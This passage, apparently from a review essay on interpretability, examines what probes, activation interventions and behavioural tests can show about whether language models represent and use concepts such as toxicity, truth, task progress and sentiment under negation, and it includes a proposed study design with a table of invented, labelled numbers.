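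| Features removed | Toxicity probe score | Next token changed | Truth probe score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the probe and the next-token prediction depend on clearly separate features. Removing the probe's features lowered its score by 60% without changing any next token, while removing the features used to predict the next token changed every token and left the probe's score almost intact. For truth, the two circuits overlap much more, and most of the probe's score depends on features they share.

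Palit and colleagues' conclusion that encoding a concept and generating text are separable computations is too broad for their evidence. They left out shared features, so the sets they selected were likely to affect one outcome and not the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, the result for toxicity was similar, but removing the truth probe's own features did not change its score.

Predicting the next token is also a narrow test of whether the model uses the toxicity features. Whether a quotation is toxic may not matter for the word that follows it, but it would matter if someone asked the model to moderate the post. Removing the features and then asking the model to moderate the post would show whether it uses them when they are relevant. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal, and they respond to derogatory words and slurs, so the probe may be detecting offensive words more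 than harmful intent.

### Why the results differ

Among the possible reasons that a readable direction has no effect on the output, the fitting method has the best evidence. Emneby and colleagues changed only the penalty, keeping the network, activations and target the same, and a probe that previously had no effect could then partly control the output. A researcher who finds that a readable direction has no effect should therefore try other ways of estimating it before concluding that the network doesn't use the concept.

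Layer and token position have to be considered together. In Haim and McNamee's month problems, intervening at an early layer works for the starting month but not for the last token. A statement such as "the model uses the month at layer 10" is therefore incomplete without a token position. Interpreting a failed patch also requires both layer and position, because later layers can bring in the original information from other tokens.

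The choice of data can hide or create agreement between readouts and steering. When Billa compared the two across concepts with different numbers of answers and different kinds of prompts, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. It rose above 0.85 when every concept had two answers, groups of similar size and consistent prompts.

Researchers have not yet separated the effect of the data from that of the model and the probe. Han and colleagues found that the next mention was easier to read than the final answer in the puzzles, but harder in the exam questions. To find out why, they planned to test two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe, but on the puzzles the probes for the next mention did not train reliably in either model. The earlier, simpler probe had read the same kind of information in Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6% accuracy, so the failure is weak evidence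 about what the activations contain. It is also still unclear whether the task, the positions or the probe reversed the result.

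## What a claim of task understanding would require

An intervention can show that a network's output depends on some piece of information, but the network may still be following the wrong rule. For example, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes networks trained to turn sentences such as "The bird will sing" into "The bird will not sing". Some training sentences had an extra clause with its own verb, but this clause never came first when the sentence had to become negative. The training data therefore fit both a rule that puts "not" before the main verb and a rule that puts it before the first verb. The networks were almost perfect on ordinary test sentences. On sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing", where the two rules give different results, they almost never put "not" in the right place.

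Suppose one of these networks stores the position of the first verb along some direction. In every ordinary test sentence that needs a "not", the first verb is also the main verb, so a probe for the main verb would succeed, and changing the value along its direction would move the "not". A researcher would have good evidence that the position can be decoded and that the network uses it, but would wrongly conclude that the direction represents the main verb. The usual controls for probes and interventions would not reveal the mistake, because the test data do not distinguish the first verb from the main verb.

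A shortcut can even give the right answer every time. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed models that read claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A model can judge this claim without counting, by checking each city separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth of these claims became decodable at about as early a layer as the truth of simple facts. For lists of five or six cities, where the shortcut fails, it became decodable only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model uses the shortcut. The results fit that conclusion, but counting two cities would also take fewer layers than counting five or six.

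### The definition of a learned world model

Li and colleagues propose to ask whether a network contains and uses a "world model" instead of whether it understands. One of their examples is a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked sentiment. Let $w$ be a state of the world (here, a reviewer with an opinion), $\alpha$ the process that turns it into text, and $f_1$ the part of the network that computes the activation. The activation contains a world model if

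$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi_1(w)$$

where $\varphi_1$ gives the true value, such as a human sentiment label, and $g$ reads a value from the activation, here that of the neuron.

This condition is easy to satisfy if $g$ can be any function, so both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same value. For example, Li and colleagues point out that statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map in a language model's activations does not show that the model learned it.

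A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the network's output gives the world model's value. Sentiment meets this condition in the review network, which outputs a character, but not in a sentiment classifier, whose task forces it to compute sentiment.

A world model is *causal* if it determines the output, completely or in some respect. Fixing the sentiment neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another produced negative text. But sentiment alone does not determine the next character, so this world model is only partly causal. A world model can also be *local*, which means it applies only to some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can expect from general-purpose systems.

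The film-review classifier that counts pleasant and unpleasant words fails the "learned" condition, because its total is a linear function of the word counts in the input. The definition therefore excludes a network that passes tests of separation, decodability and causal use. It may not exclude the network that looks for the first verb. Finding that verb takes some computation, so the network could pass as having a model of the main verb if researchers check the equation only on sentences where the first verb is also the main verb.

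### Pearl's causal hierarchy

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactuals. It illustrates these levels with a model that refuses harmful requests, where $h$ is an activation and $y$ records whether the model refuses.

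Claims about refusal can concern association, intervention or counterfactuals, and evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. At the level of association, the activation $h$ predicts refusal $y$, so $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$. This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. At the level of intervention, researchers replace the activation with $\tilde h$ and measure $p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(h:=\tilde h))$. A change in the refusal rate shows that the replacement matters for the tested prompts, but not that researchers have found the only refusal mechanism. A counterfactual claim is about a single run, such as whether a model that answered a harmful prompt $x_0$ would have refused with a different activation.

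In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a language model to compare the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The model rated 53.5% of the claims as worded more strongly than the methods allow. That figure depends on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. Reclassifying the most conventional phrases lowers the share to 47.0%. The study is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings, and Joshi and colleagues present it that way.

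Calling counterfactual claims largely unverifiable seems too pessimistic for activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt on the same network and change a single activation. It is harder to say what a model would have answered if it had taken a review to be negative, because the researcher has to know which change to the activation amounts to taking the review as negative.

The hierarchy ranks causal claims, but none of its levels requires a model to use the right concept. The word-counting classifier meets all three standards on a review that calls a film "wonderful", because removing its word total would have changed the answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that data can distinguish two concepts only if one varies without the other. If sentiment and topic always change together, no method can determine which of them a direction represents.

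### Strong decodability in a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for probes. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe works on new inputs of the kind it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after researchers change the input in a way that changes that value.

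The model π0.5 controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The concept tested was task progress, defined as the share of time remaining, which falls from 1 to 0 during a successful run. A linear probe on an early layer predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The instruction was then changed from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", while the images still came from a run with the pear. This should have counted as no progress on the new task, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned to predict progress from the images alone.

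Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe on a later layer and included examples with changed instructions, all labeled 1, meaning no progress. The probe's output stayed near 1 when the instruction changed and followed progress when it did not, although its $R^2$ on ordinary runs was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but the evidence is weaker than their definition suggests. The probe had trained on the same kind of change, so it could succeed just by detecting that the instruction did not match the scene.

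The robot mostly ignored the instruction. When Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different object and let the robot act in simulation, it reached for the original object in all 10 runs. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of two objects, it grasped the right one in only 3 of 18. The probe that ignored the instruction therefore described the robot's behaviour better than the corrected probe did. Strong decodability shows that the right information is available, but the robot was following a memorized layout.

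They also tried to steer the robot by shifting its activations along the first probe's direction, toward more progress, but it did not act as if it were further along. This is weak evidence that the robot doesn't use the progress information, because they tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

### Understanding as performance

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes to test understanding only by how well a person or machine answers questions. Researchers choose a range of questions, set a passing grade and rule out ridiculous answers, but allow ordinary mistakes and "I don't know". They can't ask every question, so they draw a random sample and calculate confidence limits. For example, if a model gives no ridiculous answers to 3,000 random questions, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of its answers in that range are ridiculous.

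People judge each other's understanding in much the same way. To find out whether a pupil understands fractions, a teacher sets varied problems, and would not fail the pupil because a brain scan found no sign of fractions. Similarly, a model that correctly judges plain, negated and ironic reviews understands the task in the sense used here, even if no probe can find sentiment in its activations. Internal evidence can explain how the model succeeds, but the model succeeds whether or not anyone has that explanation.

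Li and colleagues object that a program could predict every next board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say this program has a model of the game. Such a table is feasible only because tic-tac-toe has so few move sequences. With a vocabulary of just 1,000 words, there are $10^{60}$ sequences of 20 words, so no table could cover the possible reviews. Success across a wide enough range of inputs is therefore evidence against a lookup table.

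Simple shortcuts are a more serious problem for the behavioural view. If only 2% of reviews require attention to negation, a model that ignores it can still score 98% on a random sample. Researchers therefore need to include test cases where likely shortcuts fail. Studying a model's activations can suggest which shortcuts to look for and help predict whether the model will also succeed on untested cases.

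### A study design: sentiment and negation

To test whether a model represents the sentiment of a sentence or only of its words, researchers can pair sentences such as "The film was good" and "The film was bad" with versions that add "not". This gives four kinds of sentence, with every adjective appearing equally often with and without "not". Tigges and colleagues looked at how negation changes activations, and this design also uses interventions and examines the model's answers.

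Half of the sentences with a positive word are now negative, and half of the sentences with "not" are positive, so neither cue predicts the sentiment on its own. This matches the pattern of the square whose opposite corners share a class. If researchers add up the word embeddings in each sentence, the centroids of the positive and negative sentences coincide. Layers with random weights can still make the classes separable, so the study also needs an untrained copy of the model for comparison.

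The labels need checking too. *Linguistically Regularized LSTMs for Sentiment Classification* (2016) notes that negation can make a phrase neutral instead of reversing its sentiment, as in "not so good" and "not too bad." Several people should therefore rate each sentence, and the study should keep only the sentences with a clear sentiment.

Four hypotheses are worth distinguishing:

- Words only: the model answers from the sentiment of the adjective and ignores "not".
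- Sentence sentiment: by the middle layers, the model has combined the adjective with "not", and it answers from the result.
- Overridden: the model combines them in the same way, but later layers answer from the adjective.
- Late combination: the model keeps the adjective's sentiment and the negation separate until just before it answers.

The researchers record the last token's activation in a 24-layer model and train a probe on plain sentences only. They also estimate a direction from these sentences and replace the value along it at layer 12 while the model reads "The film was not good". One test uses the value from "The film was bad", which has the same sentiment but the opposite adjective. Another uses the value from "The film was good", which has the same adjective but the opposite sentiment.

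All numbers in the table are invented. Separation is Henry's score $S$, and values separated by slashes are for layers 2, 12 and 22.

| Measurement | Words only | Sentence sentiment | Overridden | Late combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, plain sentences | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Separation, all sentences | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.04 / 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.7 |
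| Plain-trained probe on negated sentences | 10% / 5% / 5% | 10% / 92% / 94% | 10% / 90% / 35% | 10% / 5% / 90% |
| Answers changed by value from "bad" | 85% | 4% | 4% | 82% |
| Answers changed by value from "good" | 3% | 80% | 6% | 3% |
| Correct answers, plain sentences | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct answers, negated sentences | 5% | 94% | 8% | 93% |

Even strong results on plain sentences cannot separate the hypotheses. Answers to negated sentences can't distinguish "words only" from "overridden", or "sentence sentiment" from "late combination". The probe's accuracy at layer 12 distinguishes the hypotheses within each pair, and the swaps show whether the model uses the value the probe detects. If "late combination" is correct, a researcher who looked only at layer 12 would wrongly conclude that a model that answers 93% of negated sentences correctly cannot tell "not good" from "good".

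A real model may represent both the word's sentiment and the sentence's. Let $a$ be the centroid of plain sentences with positive words minus that of plain sentences with negative words, and let $b$ be the same difference for negated sentences. The part that follows the word is $u=(a+b)/2$, and the part that follows the sentence is $s=(a-b)/2$. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain sentences points along $a$. On average, it ranks negated sentences correctly only if $a\cdot b$ is negative, and

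$$a\cdot b=(u+s)\cdot(u-s)=\|u\|^2-\|s\|^2$$

The probe therefore gets negated sentences backwards whenever the word part is longer than the sentence part. For example, if the word part has length 3 and the sentence part has length 2, the probe fails even though the model represents the sentence's sentiment quite strongly. Researchers should also train a probe on all four kinds of sentence and swap the two parts separately.

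A model could still get the right answers in this design by judging the adjective and reversing its answer whenever the sentence contains "not". Testing "The film was good, not long" would expose this rule, because the model would wrongly label the sentence negative. The model might also have memorized "not good" as a phrase, so the study should include less common wordings such as "Nobody could call it good". A positive result would support a claim about the kinds of negation tested, but not about irony or faint praise.

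### What existing models do with negation

The closest real results are about truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes ranked almost every false statement above the true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked the statements correctly.

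Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along a direction that reverses under negation, like the word part above, and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction's share was about 0.38 and the other's was about 0.10. The shares were about equal at layer 12, and the non-reversing direction dominated after that. The formula predicts that a probe should change from wrong to right at roughly layer 12. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe, but it uses a lenient criterion, counting any ranking score above chance as success.

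*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares probes with the models' own answers on a scale where 4.54 is the maximum, 0 is chance and negative values mean the order is reversed. On negated statements about cities, the probe scored 4.54 in two base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The models' answers scored 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus, and rose to 3.36 and 4.54 after training on example dialogues. Laubrock concludes that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation but did not use the result.

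The probe scores may not support this. A negated statement is true exactly when its city and country do not match, so a probe trained only on negated statements could score well by detecting the mismatch, without any information about "not". When Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements, it got the negated ones backwards in both base models. These models may therefore be closer to "words only" than to "overridden". A probe trained on plain and negated statements together would be a better test.

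In OLMo 2, patching the trained model's layer-12 activations for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, so training had changed how the model represents the statement itself. In Apertus, the same kind of patch transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement came from activations after the statement.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for overriding. It tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer on 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of plain ones. But adding "not" shifted their preference in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time. That shift is weak evidence on its own, because a model that merely became less confident after "not" would show it too. The stronger evidence is that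 blocking attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. In the two models studied in detail, middle layers also promoted suitable alternatives, such as solids for "not gas". About a third of the answers were still wrong with attention blocked, so the later layers can't be the only problem.

Researchers can also intervene on negation itself. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) estimated a negation direction from pairs such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Adding or subtracting this direction while six models translated new sentences reversed the meaning in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and language, while random directions typically had no effect. This doesn't show that the models understand negation, because a model can translate "not" without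 working out its implications. The same intervention would still be useful in the sentiment study. If adding the negation direction to "The film was good" changes the translation but not the sentiment judgement, the model represents the negation without using it to judge sentiment.

### Claims and the evidence they need

Every claim in the table applies to a particular model and set of inputs, and claims about activations also apply to a particular layer and token position.

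| Claim | Least evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The classes lie apart | Separation on new inputs clearly above that for shuffled labels | Several suitable measures find no more separation than shuffled labels give |
| The network learned the separation | More separation than in the word embeddings and an untrained copy | Either baseline separates the classes equally well |
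| The concept is decodable | A probe beats word baselines and control tasks on new inputs | Even the best available probes do no better than the baselines |
| The probe follows the concept and not a cue | The same probe stays correct when the concept and the cue change separately | Its output follows the cue |
| The model uses the information | A specific intervention changes the output more than matched controls do | The output stays the same after an intervention that verifiably changes the information and leaves no backup |
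| The model answers from sentence sentiment, not word sentiment | Swaps change answers according to the sentence's sentiment, including in unusual wordings | Swaps change answers according to the word's sentiment |
| The model understands the task within a stated range | Correct answers in varied cases where known shortcuts fail | Systematic errors that match a shortcut, even when the instructions and answer format are clear |
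| The model lacks the concept | Failure in varied behavioural tests and with strong probes across layers and positions | Success on new cases that no known shortcut can explain |
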